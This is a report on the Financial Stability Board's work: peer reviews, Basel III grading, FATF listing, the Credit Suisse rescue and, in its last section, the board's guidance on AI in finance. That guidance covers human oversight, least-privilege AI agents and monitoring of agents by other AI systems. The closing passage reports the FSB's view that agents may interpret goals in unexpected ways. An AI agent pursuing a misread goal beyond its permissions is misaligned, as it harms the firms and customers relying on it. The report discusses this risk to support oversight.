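The FSB secretariat leads the drafting of the peer review report. The main text should run to about 15 pages for a country review and no more than about 25 for a thematic review. Where they can, the reviewers distinguish countries that lack the legal powers or staff to act from those that are unwilling to. They recommend actions, with deadlines where possible, but give no grades. The authorities under review correct factual errors and may add a reply, which the FSB publishes with the report.

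The draft report goes to the standards committee at least two weeks before the committee debates it. The country under review may attend even if it has no seat on the committee, and it explains how it intends to respond before the discussion starts. The committee then revises the report and sends it to the Plenary for approval. The Plenary approves reports by consensus, but a single country cannot block a report that a clear majority supports, so a country cannot veto its own review.

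The FSB publishes the report as soon as the Plenary approves it. The country may ask the Plenary to remove highly market-sensitive information, such as details of weak points in its banks, but political embarrassment is not a sufficient reason. One to two years later, the country sends the committee a short note on its progress. If the country has done too little, the committee can propose a letter from the FSB's chair, a discussion in the Plenary or, as a stronger step, publication of the Plenary's concerns on the FSB's website.

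A country review takes six to nine months and a thematic review nine to twelve. The programme is badly suited to giving early warning because years pass between a country's reviews, and those reviews do not assess its current vulnerabilities. The FSB's *Implementation Monitoring* page lists a review of Switzerland's rules for its largest banks, which the FSB published in February 2024, eleven months after Credit Suisse collapsed. The review led to recommendations for strengthening those rules.

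### The 2025 review of crypto-assets

In July 2023 the FSB published recommendations on regulating crypto-assets, which are digital tokens such as Bitcoin recorded on a shared digital ledger. The recommendations cover businesses that trade, hold or lend these tokens and issuers of "global" stablecoins, meaning those that could come into use across many countries. According to the FSB (2025), the crypto-asset market was worth about $4 trillion by early August 2025, nearly double its value a year earlier. Stablecoins made up just under $290 billion of that.

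The review of how countries had applied the recommendations appeared in October 2025. Arthur Yuen of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority led a team of 12 experts, most from national authorities, with one each from the ECB, the IMF and the World Bank. Some countries outside the FSB volunteered to take part. The reviewers sorted jurisdictions by how far their rules had progressed, counting the EU as a single jurisdiction.

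| Stage in August 2025 | Crypto-asset businesses | Global stablecoins |
|---|---|---|
| No framework | 6 | 11 |
| Partial rules | 3 | 3 |
| Plans under public discussion | 4 | 6 |
| Rules proposed but not final | 4 | 4 |
| Final rules | 11 | 5 |
| Total | 28 | 29 |

The totals differ because the United States appears only under stablecoins. The only FSB members with final stablecoin rules were the EU, Hong Kong and Japan. Few finished frameworks fully matched the recommendations. Many lacked adequate requirements for issuers' capital, for example, or for winding up a failed issuer. In the FSB's announcement, Yuen called progress "incomplete, uneven and inconsistent" and warned that this creates opportunities for regulatory arbitrage, in which firms do business from wherever the rules are weakest.

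The eight recommendations are addressed to jurisdictions in general, the FSB and other international bodies, so most of the pressure probably comes from the table that names each country. Its categories are crude. China and Saudi Arabia are in the lowest one although they ban crypto-asset activities altogether, and a country can reach the highest with rules that do not work, because the reviewers did not test effectiveness. Under the handbook's timetable, the first progress report is due between October 2026 and October 2027.

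A 2024 thematic review of money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and are vulnerable to runs, had similar results. According to the FSB's summary, carried by the trade site Finadium, seven members had introduced or adjusted tools since the board's 2021 proposals, while the EU, South Africa and the United Kingdom were still working on reforms.

### The Basel Committee's grades

The Basel Committee has reviewed countries' bank rules since 2012 and, unlike the FSB, gives grades. Assessors from other member countries compare the text of a country's rules with the committee's standards. They do not examine how supervisors apply those rules or whether individual banks have enough capital. They grade 14 components of the main capital standards as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant, and then give an overall grade.

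In December 2014 the Basel Committee graded the EU "materially non-compliant" overall. It found eight components of the EU's capital rules compliant and four largely compliant (*Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union concluded*, 2014). The component for banks that calculate credit risk with their own models was materially non-compliant. EU law let these banks permanently exempt some loans from their models, and it reduced the capital required for loans to small and medium-sized businesses, a discount that the Basel standards did not contain.

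The lowest-graded component concerned derivatives. The Basel standards require banks to hold capital against the risk that the other party to a derivative becomes less creditworthy, which lowers the contract's value even without a default. EU law exempted contracts with several kinds of customer from this requirement. The exemption mattered because banks everywhere compete for this business.

The same day, the Basel Committee published *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the United States concluded*, which gave the United States a better overall grade, "largely compliant". *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, noted that every other jurisdiction assessed by then had done better than the EU. Basel III is the committee's package of bank rules written after the crisis.

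The full report, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014), includes the EU's reply. A Canadian supervisor led the assessment, with six experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. The European authorities praised the team's work and admitted that the derivatives exemption departed from the standard. But the committee had decided that September to make major changes to the requirement the exemption applied to, and the authorities saw little point in changing the law before the new version was ready. They disputed several other findings and pointed out that every EU bank in the sample remained well capitalised after correction for the differences.

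The methodology did not let assessors give credit for EU rules that were stricter than Basel's. This protects the standards as minimums, since a country cannot make up for a loophole in one rule by being stricter in another. It also means that the grade is a poor measure of how safe the EU's banks were.

The credit rating agency Fitch thought that correcting the major faults would require changes to the EU's capital regulation (The Global Treasurer, *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, 2014). Such changes need the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments. In 2017 the Basel Committee published follow-up reports on the EU and 13 other jurisdictions, but the assessed authorities had supplied the reports themselves (Basel Committee, 2017).

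When the EU amended the regulation in 2019, it extended the small-business discount, which the assessors had criticised, to larger loans. A further package took effect in 2024, a decade after the grade, with most of its rules applying from January 2025 (PostTrade 360, 2024). It kept the derivatives exemption, the provision that had scored worst. The Basel Committee plans to publish its next assessment of the EU's risk-weighted capital rules in the second quarter of 2029.

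Elsewhere the assessments led countries to make many changes to their rules. The Basel Committee finished its first round of reviews in December 2016 and counted more than 1,000 deviations from its standards among its members. Members corrected the large majority during the assessments, when doing so could still improve their grades. The EU's case suggests why some deviations remained. A central bank or supervisor that writes its own rules can amend them within months, but the EU's most serious deviations were in legislation that politicians had adopted deliberately.

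### Naming non-cooperative countries

Peer review and grading apply only to FSB members. In April 2009, G20 leaders asked the FSB to develop a set of measures for non-member countries, which it began to use in March 2010. The FSB's *Initiative on Cooperation and Information Exchange* focused on whether a country's supervisors share information with foreign ones. A supervisor in London cannot judge a bank's foreign subsidiary if the local authority refuses to answer questions about it.

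The FSB chose about 60 jurisdictions to evaluate, including its own members and the most financially important non-members. It relied on the detailed IMF–World Bank assessments and on whether a country had signed IOSCO's agreement for exchanging information between securities regulators. Where the evidence was weak or missing, a team of experts began confidential talks with the country's authorities. The FSB offered technical help and could threaten publicity and tighter supervision of business with the country.

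In November 2011 the FSB published the names of all the jurisdictions it had evaluated. ForexLive, a financial news site, reported that 41 of the 61 already met the standards well enough. By December 2014 the figure was 46 of 60, according to the FSB's *Global adherence to regulatory and supervisory standards on international cooperation* (2014). Another 13 were taking the recommended steps, including four FSB members: Argentina, Indonesia, Russia and Turkey.

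The FSB listed only two countries as non-cooperative, Libya and Venezuela, both in April 2011. It listed them for failing to enter into dialogue rather than for having weak rules. It suspended Libya's evaluation after the fall of the Gaddafi regime. Venezuela remained on the list, and in June 2014 the FSB advised financial institutions to use "appropriate caution" when doing business there. A government could therefore avoid the list by answering letters and agreeing to a plan. That may have been the intention, since the FSB mainly wanted reluctant authorities to start talking.

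In 2014 the FSB added a tougher measure to its toolbox, the option of excluding a listed country's supervisors from the supervisory colleges of large cross-border firms. Each member authority would decide for itself, case by case and under its existing powers, whether to use any of the measures. The IMF and the World Bank could not take part in decisions to list countries because of their legal frameworks.

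### The FATF's lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 created in 1989 to combat money laundering, is not based on a treaty either, yet it puts strong pressure on countries that fall short of its standards. Assessors from other countries compare a country's laws with the FATF's 40 recommendations and judge in 11 areas whether they work in practice. A country with poor results normally has about a year to improve. If it does too little, the FATF agrees a plan with its government and places it on a public list of jurisdictions "under increased monitoring", known as the grey list. The FATF's *Improving Global AML/CFT Compliance* (2014) reports that every country then on the list had given a written commitment to improve at a high political level.

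The black list is for countries with serious failings that endanger others. In its June statement, the FATF (2014) called on all countries to apply counter-measures, which can include limits on financial dealings, against the worst cases. In October 2025 the black list contained Iran, Myanmar and North Korea. The FATF updates both lists three times a year, so a country that finishes its plan does not have to wait long for removal.

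Banks do most of the enforcing. National authorities pass the FATF's lists on to them, as the US Treasury's financial crime unit did in an advisory that also reminded American banks of sanctions against Iran and North Korea (FinCEN, 2014). The FATF does not ask for automatic extra checks on grey-listed countries, but EU law requires them for countries on the EU's own high-risk list, which largely follows the FATF's. For a payment involving one of these countries, a bank must ask where the money came from and why the customer is sending it, and a senior manager must approve the relationship. Some banks turn the business away because of the extra work.

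In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of national income on average. The true effect may be smaller, because grey-listed countries often have other troubles that drive investors away, and statistical controls can only partly account for them. Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki (2016) found a more modest effect in records of international bank payments. Listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change.

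Listing also leads countries to change their laws. Julia Morse (2019) found that listed countries criminalised terrorist financing sooner than comparable unlisted countries. The effect was stronger in countries that depended more on international finance, which suggests that the financial consequences of listing caused at least some of the change. Countries also act to avoid being listed. South Africa amended several laws at once in December 2022, when a listing looked likely. The FATF still grey-listed it two months later, gave it a plan of 22 actions, and removed it from the list in October 2025.

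New laws do not necessarily change what happens in practice. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested this for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014) by posing as customers who wanted to set up companies without revealing who owned them. They emailed more than 3,700 firms that create companies, in 182 countries. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification, although the FATF's standards call for it. Firms in small tax havens, which had faced years of outside pressure, were stricter than those in rich countries, and American firms were among the laxest.

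The FATF rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership in 2006 and again in 2016, but never put it on its public lists of countries with weak controls. Congress passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to disclose their owners, but the Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025. Listing puts pressure on countries whose banks need access to dollars, so the threat is weaker against the United States, which issues them.

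### Peers, investors and foreign regulators

The best evidence for peer pressure is that members of the Basel Committee corrected most of the 1,000 deviations found in their rules before the assessors published their findings. Investors' reactions therefore cannot have prompted the corrections, although fear of them might have. Officials probably did not want a poor grade in front of colleagues they met several times a year. Some of the deviations must also have been drafting mistakes that nobody wanted to defend, but the total does not show how many. The EU's lawmakers, who did not attend those meetings, had much less reason to care what the committee thought.

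Evidence that investors punish a country for poor bank rules is weak. Fitch argued in 2014 that full compliance would help restore investors' confidence in how European banks measured risk, but this was a judgement, not a measurement of investors' reactions. EU banks still looked well capitalised after the assessors' corrections, so investors had little cause for alarm. Money does leave countries on the FATF's grey list, but it is hard to tell whether banks and investors are responding to bad news or to the cost of the additional checks.

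The evidence is firmer for access to foreign markets, mainly because regulators can write conditions for access into law. Since 1991, American law has generally required a foreign bank that wants to open a branch in the United States to show that its home authorities supervise the whole group. *The Politics of Banking Regulation in Developing Countries* (2020), by Emily Jones and colleagues, covers 11 cases outside the Basel Committee, most of them in Africa. Some governments adopted Basel standards to attract foreign capital or help their banks expand abroad, and some regulators did so to keep up with their peers. The cases show that all three pressures can matter, but not how much each one does. In Angola, the authorities adopted international standards mainly to satisfy foreign observers and did much less to enforce them.

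## What the board has achieved and where it has fallen short

By 2025 so many countries had fallen behind on promised reforms that the G20, under South Africa's presidency, asked for a review. The FSB (2025) appointed Randal Quarles to lead it. Quarles had chaired the board from 2018 to 2021 and had been the US Federal Reserve's first vice chair for supervision. His group had to review 15 years of reform and recommend how the FSB could better encourage countries to carry out what they had agreed. The FSB stressed that Quarles was an outsider, but the group's other four members all sat in the FSB's Plenary, and one of them, Ryozo Himino of the Bank of Japan, chaired the committee that runs the peer reviews.

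The group's interim report, the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), appeared in October 2025. The group did no new fieldwork for it, but compiled material already published by the FSB, the standard-setting bodies and the IMF, some of it based on countries' descriptions of themselves. Quarles reported much progress but also a "concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years".

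| Reform | State in October 2025 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Basel III, 2010 standards | Mostly in force, often years late | Timeliness |
| Basel III, 2017 standards | Incomplete | No American timetable; trading rules late in several places |
| Loss-absorbing debt for the largest banks | In force in every relevant member except Brazil | Practical obstacles to using it across borders |
| Powers to wind up failing firms | Most advanced for banks | Insurers, clearing houses, emergency funding |
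| Bankers' pay | Banks ahead of insurers and asset managers | Uneven adoption outside banking |
| Over-the-counter derivatives | Largely complete | Use of the data that firms report |
| Money market and other open-ended funds | Uneven | Investors can leave faster than funds can sell |
| Crypto-assets | Final rules in 11 of 28 jurisdictions | Stablecoins, with final rules in 5 of 29 |

Governments have carried out their oldest commitments most fully. The group suggested that memories of the crisis motivated governments at first, and that the pandemic later changed their priorities. Both explanations are plausible, but the report did not test either. The later reforms were also harder because they concern funds and crypto-asset firms, which many bank supervisors have no power over.

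Bailey told G20 ministers the same month that the board would turn from writing policy to monitoring it and helping countries apply it, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB issues letter and G20 implementation monitoring review interim report* (2025). The group's next report, published on 14 October 2026, contained the findings on national differences and over-detailed recommendations that Portfolio reported. The FSB had promised a final report in 2026 that would also assess its monitoring tools. The FSB's *Reports to the G20* page calls the October document the "second report", gives its subject as how the board develops policy, and lists no later report from the group, so the assessment of the monitoring tools may still be to come.

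### The last part of Basel III

The Basel Committee finished the last part of Basel III in December 2017, and members were due to apply it by January 2023. Its best-known provision, the "output floor", limits how far a bank can reduce its capital requirement by measuring risk with its own models. If the committee's standard formulas put a bank's risk-weighted assets at $1 trillion and the bank's models put them at $600 billion, the bank must count at least 72.5% of the standard figure, or $725 billion, once the floor is fully phased in. Its 8% minimum capital requirement then rises from $48 billion to $58 billion. Other provisions replace the rules on trading losses, losses from fraud and system failures, and the derivatives risk that the EU had partly exempted.

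American regulators proposed their version in July 2023. It would have raised large banks' common equity requirements by about 16% overall, and the banks campaigned against it, including on television. The Federal Reserve offered in 2024 to roughly halve the increase, but no final rule followed. In October 2025 the FSB noted that the United States had no revised timetable. The British regulator postponed its rules to January 2027, partly to see what the Americans would do. The EU has applied most of the package since January 2025, but it has twice delayed the trading rules, now to January 2027. JD Supra's *Prudential regulation in 2026* quotes the official reason for the delay, to align with other major jurisdictions and "preserve the global level playing field".

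That phrase had always been an argument for adopting the standards, but once the largest member stopped, it became an argument for waiting. Regulators who wanted to go ahead had to explain to their own banks why those banks should bear the cost first. Public reporting helped only by showing who was late. G20 communiqués mentioned Basel III 27 times between 2009 and 2024, usually to welcome progress or to urge full and timely adoption.

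In March 2026 the Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reported that about 75% of members had applied the final standards or would shortly do so. The others had told the committee their plans. This count gives a small banking system the same weight as the American one. Quarles's group also looked at market size, and judged some of the gaps material because of it. It worried that nearly 20 years would pass between the first work on Basel III and its full application.

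The 2010 standards, which made banks hold more capital and more assets they can sell quickly, are a much better result. Most members have them in force, and the Basel Committee's assessors found the national versions largely consistent with the text. Banks entered the pandemic in 2020 with far more capital than they had in 2007. The Committee credited the reforms with shielding the world's banks from a worse crisis in 2023.

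### Derivatives, funds and payments

Derivatives reform is probably the board's clearest success. Before 2008 nobody knew how much AIG owed or to whom. The G20 wanted standard contracts to go through clearing houses (central counterparties), which stand between the two sides and collect collateral from both every day. For contracts too unusual to clear, the two sides must exchange collateral with each other. The seller of a credit default swap therefore has to put up cash as its position worsens, instead of all at once after a downgrade. Firms must also report their trades to databases called trade repositories. By 2025 only countries with a small share of world trading had much left to do on these reforms, although the authorities had made less progress in using the data.

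The reform also moved a great deal of risk into the clearing houses. Fourteen of them are systemically important in more than one jurisdiction, and PostTrade 360's *FSB rounds up 2025 with latest resolution report* describes "continued progress" in planning for their failure. Quarles's group, however, could find no source showing how far countries had applied the FSB's resolution standard to clearing houses, and no large clearing house has failed since the standard came out.

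The FSB has made less progress on money market funds. The US government had to support them in 2008 and again in March 2020, when investors rushed for cash at the start of the pandemic. Only seven members had acted on the FSB's 2021 proposals by 2024, and the board planned to assess in 2026 whether the changes work, according to Finadium.

The G20 set targets for the results of cross-border payment reform as well as for rules. Three-quarters of retail payments should arrive within an hour by the end of 2027, and the average cost should be no more than 1%. The indicators for 2025 had improved only slightly since 2023, and the FSB thought the world was unlikely to meet the targets on time, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB Publishes Consolidated Progress Report for G20 Roadmap on Cross-Border Payments*. Money that migrants send home was arriving faster, but the FSB described its average cost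 as "sticky". Officials had meanwhile reached notable milestones in their policy work. Regulators can remove legal obstacles to cheap payments, but banks and transfer companies still decide what to charge. Most of the other reforms have no numerical targets for results, so it is harder to notice when countries adopt a rule and little changes.

### The 2021 evaluation of "too big to fail"

The FSB's most serious attempt to measure effects was its evaluation of the rules for very large banks, published in 2021. Claudia Buch, then vice-president of Germany's central bank, led the work, which mainly examined whether lenders still expected governments to rescue these banks.

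Nobody can directly observe the expectation of a government rescue, but it should lower the interest rates that banks pay. If it saves a bank 0.2 percentage points a year on $500 billion of debt, taxpayers are in effect giving it $1 billion a year. The evaluators looked at how cheaply the largest banks could borrow, and at other market measures of risk, and compared these banks with others before and after the reforms. They also built an index of how far each country had gone in giving authorities the power to wind up a bank, making large banks easier to wind up, and settling who would bear the losses.

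The evaluators concluded that the reforms had made banks more resilient and easier to wind up, and that the benefits to society exceeded the costs. Market prices suggested that investors found the new rules credible. The evaluators found no material damage to the supply of credit, since other lenders had made up for any reduction in lending by the largest banks. The index showed large advances in the countries where these banks have their headquarters, but incomplete reforms in several others.

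The evidence has limits. The new capital rules, the resolution rules and years of very low interest rates all came in the same decade, so statistical comparisons can separate their effects only roughly. The FSB was also judging its own policy. And no bank on its list had failed by 2021, so the prices reflected only what investors expected a government to do. The Swiss government faced that decision with Credit Suisse in 2023.

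### Credit Suisse, March 2023

At the end of 2022, Credit Suisse reported common equity of about 14% of risk-weighted assets, well above the minimum. But after years of scandals and losses, its clients had moved about 110 billion Swiss francs out in the last quarter of that year, and withdrawals sped up again in March 2023, when the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in California frightened depositors elsewhere.

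Under the agreed plan, the Swiss regulator, FINMA, would have taken control of Credit Suisse over a weekend and converted about 57 billion francs of its bonds into shares. The bank would have reopened on Monday with new owners and a great deal of new capital. FINMA had prepared for this, but on Sunday 19 March the government announced instead that UBS, the country's other giant bank, would buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs.

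The state guaranteed up to 100 billion francs of central bank loans and up to 9 billion of UBS's possible losses. FINMA cancelled about 16 billion francs of Additional Tier 1 bonds, which are designed to take losses early. Shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, received UBS shares. Holders of the 57 billion francs of ordinary loss-absorbing bonds lost nothing. UBS gave up the guarantees that August, so taxpayers did not pay.

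The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that using the plan would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Converting the bonds might also have conflicted with US securities law, because many of them had American investors. A sale was also easier to explain to depositors, who were rapidly withdrawing their money.

In its own account, published in October 2023, the FSB concluded that the resolution framework was credible and that the loss-absorbing bonds, the planning and years of contact between supervisors had limited the damage. It asked for improvements in five areas, including better emergency funding and practical arrangements for converting bonds into shares. The plan did give the Swiss authorities an alternative and may have strengthened their position with UBS, and the cancelled Additional Tier 1 bonds absorbed losses. But the FSB's reading is generous,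 because the policy was meant to convince lenders that a government would use bail-in on a giant bank, and the first government to face the choice preferred a merger with public guarantees. The merger also left Switzerland with one very large bank that no other Swiss bank could rescue.

The episode reflects worse on the board's monitoring than on its rules. A bank that has just received new capital may still run out of cash, so the FSB's resolution standard calls for a temporary public source of funding, and the board published guidance on it in 2016. By 2018, IMF and World Bank assessors had pointed out gaps in several member countries. Yet the FSB never comprehensively checked countries' compliance with this part of the standard, and in March 2023 Switzerland had no such arrangement in its law and had to create one by emergency decree. The board developed methods for testing a country's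 compliance with the whole standard, for banks in 2016 and for insurers in 2020, but by October 2025 nobody had carried out such a test.

When the FSB did examine emergency funding, in a peer review published in 2026, it found that fewer than half of the jurisdictions had arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to use, according to Reuters' *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding*. *Q&A* (Wood, 2026), an interview with the FSB's secretary general, names China and the EU among those that fell short. Twelve of the 29 banks on the FSB's list are based there. Switzerland has since proposed far-reaching reforms, and Quarles's group called it "far from ideal" for a country to need a major crisis first.

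### Rules for the last crisis

Critics often say that regulators prepare for the last crisis, and their best example is Silicon Valley Bank. Its customers, mostly technology companies with deposits far above the insured limit, withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, about a quarter of all its deposits. The Basel liquidity rule, which drew on the experience of 2008, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets for a month of stress. It assumes that companies like these will withdraw 40% of their uninsured deposits over the 30 days.

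The rule did not apply to Silicon Valley Bank anyway. The Basel standards are meant for internationally active banks, and the United States had relaxed its requirements for middle-sized banks in 2019, after Congress changed the law. Quarles ran that policy at the Federal Reserve. In a 2023 inquiry, the Fed concluded that the changes had weakened supervision and that the bank would have failed the old liquidity test by December 2022, though Quarles denied that the changes had contributed to the collapse. The failure therefore has less to do with the standard than with a national decision about where to apply it.

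The stronger evidence for the critics comes from outside banking. In the foreword to the interim report, Quarles proposed a useful yardstick: how often the authorities have to step in on an extraordinary basis. They did so three times between March 2020 and March 2023. Central banks supported bond markets and funds at the start of the pandemic. In September 2022 the Bank of England bought government bonds to stop a spiral of forced sales by British pension funds that had used borrowed money. The third intervention, the rescues of March 2023, was the only one that began with banks.

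The board had seen the danger. G20 leaders asked it for recommendations on shadow banking in November 2010, and it has worked on the subject ever since. But it was slow to turn that work into recommendations, and it finished the ones on borrowing by investment funds only in July 2025, nearly three years after the British episode. The bank reforms also pushed some risky business out of banks and into these funds, so their success may have made the later problem worse.

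### Who gets a say

Poor countries have little part in the board's work, and Jones and colleagues found that some adopt standards they did not help to write. Late in 2025 the United States announced that it would not invite South Africa, the board's only African member, to the G20 meetings it would host in 2026, although South Africa kept its seats on the board. The usual defence of limited membership is that a body that works by consensus cannot include 190 governments, and that a bank failure in Lusaka does not endanger banks in London. That is reasonable for rules about giant banks, but less convincing for the cost of sending money home, which matters greatly to poor countries and is one of the areas where the FSB has achieved least.

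A related complaint is that financial firms have too much influence. Most respondents to the board's consultations have a business interest, because few other people have the time or knowledge to comment on subjects such as clearing-house collateral. Officials also move between public and private jobs. Quarles had been a partner at the private equity firm Carlyle and ran an investment firm while leading the review.

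Access does not guarantee success, though. In June 2010 the Institute of International Finance, the large banks' association, predicted that Basel III would leave output in the United States, the euro area and Japan about 3% lower by 2015. A group that the FSB and the Basel Committee had set up estimated that each extra percentage point of capital would reduce output by at most about 0.2%. The committee adopted the higher requirements but gave the banks until 2019 to meet them. Kevin Young (2012), in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?*, similarly found that in earlier negotiations over bank capital the banks had excellent access to the committee but did not regularly get what they wanted. The American campaign of 2023 was more successful, but it took place in Washington after the international standard was final, so keeping lobbyists out of Basel would not have prevented it.

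### Flexibility and the United States

These weaknesses raise the question of why the FSB's rules should not be binding. One answer is that large states would leave if they were, or would never have joined. Chris Brummer (2010), in *Why Soft Law Dominates International Finance*, argued that regulators choose informal agreements because they are quick to reach and easy to revise. Non-binding rules also let a legislature refuse what its own officials negotiated abroad, which many people would count as a democratic safeguard. Similarly, under the interim report, each member keeps the right to decide when and how to apply a recommendation, but is expected to follow through on what it agreed to.

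The United States is the best test of this argument, because it would lose the least by leaving. In January 2017 a senior Republican in Congress, Patrick McHenry, told the Federal Reserve to stop negotiating in international bodies such as the FSB. Less than two years later Quarles, whom President Trump had appointed to the Fed, became chair of the FSB.

The second Trump administration has been harsher towards international bodies in general. In January 2025, just before it took office, the Federal Reserve left the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks concerned with climate change. That April the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States should not leave decisions about bank capital to international bodies and would borrow from Basel only what suited it. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from 66 international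 organisations, but the FSB was not among them.

The administration has instead used the board for its own purposes. The 2026 work programme includes results that the FSB must deliver to the American presidency of the G20, according to Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 12 2025* (2025), and it emphasises stablecoins and "modernising" regulation. In October 2026 the FSB published eight draft principles for modernisation. Dinheiro Vivo's *Conselho de Estabilidade Financeira propõe modernizar supervisão dos bancos* reports that they followed complaints from some countries that capital and liquidity rules hold back growth. The text is a compromise in which members would keep or improve the present level of resilience and apply agreed standards, but in a way that fits each country's laws and circumstances.

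The next day Michelle Bowman, who now holds Quarles's old post at the Federal Reserve, urged international regulators to concentrate on material risks. *Fed's Bowman Says Regulators Must Focus On Material Risks* (Jarvis, 2026) reports her complaint about "less valuable work" that in her view rests on flawed assessments of Silicon Valley Bank's collapse. Her criticism comes from a participant that wants to change the agenda, which is consistent with the view that a loose arrangement keeps large states involved. It does not prove that view, because the United States would lose influence over other countries' rules if it left, whatever the FSB's legal form. The administration's freedom to take part on these terms also left the last part of Basel III without an American timetable. The public can comment on the draft principles until 8 January 2027.

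## How the board has handled AI in finance

The FSB took years to turn its work on investment funds into recommendations. Keeping pace with AI is harder, because the models banks use can change a good deal between Plenary meetings. The FSB has published work on AI since 2017 and finished its first practical guidance for financial firms in October 2026.

### From the first warning to the first survey

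In November 2017 the FSB assessed AI and machine learning, in which a program learns patterns from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Financial firms were already using machine learning to score loan applicants, detect fraud and trade. The FSB warned that firms might come to depend on a few technology suppliers that no financial regulator oversaw, and that a model's decisions might be impossible to explain. It advised authorities to keep monitoring the technology and proposed no rules.

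The FSB returned to the subject on 14 November 2024. Its announcement, carried in Mondo Visione's *FSB Assesses The Financial Stability Implications Of Artificial Intelligence*, listed four weaknesses. Firms depended on a few suppliers, and firms using similar models might all buy or sell at the same time. AI could make cyber attacks worse, and firms might rely on faulty models or poor data. The FSB thought existing rules covered many of these dangers, but wanted authorities to collect better data and check whether the rules were sufficient.

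The next report, in October 2025, dealt with data on AI adoption. The FSB surveyed and interviewed its members and consulted outsiders, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI. One obstacle was the lack of shared definitions. If one regulator counts a bank's spam filter as AI and another counts only chatbots, nobody can usefully compare their figures. Eight years after the first warning about suppliers, many regulators probably still did not know how much their banks depended on those suppliers.

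### Anthropic's Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic, an American AI company, announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Banks were an obvious worry because they run a lot of old software and rely on many of the same systems. The FSB gathered information about the model from its members. Their reports seem to have stayed confidential, like most of the board's discussions. Bailey said in April that Mythos posed major cybersecurity risks, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026).

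National authorities advised firms sooner than the board did. On 15 May the British finance ministry, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They said that these models' cyber capabilities already exceeded those of a skilled practitioner, at greater speed and lower cost, and urged firms to plan for the risks. The Bank of England, which Bailey leads, had advised British firms nearly a month before the board he chairs published a draft.

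### Twelve practices for firms that use AI

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) published its draft *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 10 June 2026. Ho Hern Shin of Singapore's central bank led the working group, which answered to the supervisory and regulatory cooperation committee, now chaired by Michelle Bowman. The FSB said the practices were due to go to the American presidency of the G20 in October, which probably explains why the public had six weeks to comment instead of the usual 60 days.

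| Group | Practice | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| The whole firm | 1. Strategy | Fit its use of AI to its business plan and the risks its directors accept |
| | 2. Accountability | Decide who answers for what |
| | 3. Risk management | Record where it uses AI and add AI to its existing risk controls |
| | 4. Adaptability | Update skills and controls as AI changes |
| Each use of AI | 5. Risk assessment | Judge how important and risky the use is, at the start and afterwards |
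| | 6. Selection | Choose a model that suits the task |
| | 7. Data | Keep data accurate, complete and secure |
| | 8. Explainability | Prefer models it can explain, or add other controls |
| | 9. Performance | Test before launch and keep testing |
| | 10. Human oversight | Give people the ability and authority to step in |
| Threats and suppliers | 11. Cyber security | Rehearse AI-enabled attacks and share information about them |
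| | 12. Outside suppliers | Manage its dependence on other companies' AI |

Large firms, and those that use AI in critical functions, may need stronger versions of these practices, while a small firm can apply only the relevant ones. The FSB illustrates some of the practices with anonymous cases. In one case, a large international bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to outperform the existing model. Tests showed that it did not do so consistently, and that its training data did not resemble the data it would process in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one.

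Under practice 10, the amount of human oversight depends on the task. A person might approve every decision on health insurance claims, but step into a customer service chat only when the customer becomes frustrated. For automated trading, the FSB mentions a switch that shuts the system down. It also wants firms to check that oversight works, for instance by looking for staff who approve everything the system recommends.

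Practice 12 comes closest to addressing the companies that build AI. A bank often cannot see what data a supplier used to train its model, and the supplier may change the model without adequate notice. The FSB advises banks to secure contractual rights to information and audits, and to plan for losing the supplier. If a bank still cannot learn enough about the model, the FSB advises it to test the model further, limit it to less important tasks or not use it.

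### Agents and the "synthetic employees"

AI agents are systems that plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement. In a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 52% of financial respondents said they used AI agents, and more than half of those were using them in pilot projects, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026).

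An agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and make a mistake at any of them. If it gets each step right 99.5% of the time, and errors are independent, it will finish a 200-step task without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Staff cannot realistically watch every step as it happens. The June draft therefore recommended giving each agent its own identity and the fewest permissions it needs, requiring human approval for payments above a set amount, and keeping a record of the agent's steps. Where people cannot keep up, other AI systems may monitor the agents, although the firm and its staff remain accountable.

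The draft also suggested that, as firms used more agents, they could adapt their personnel controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped this idea from the final version of 15 October. It said instead that firms should recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret goals in unexpected ways, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*.

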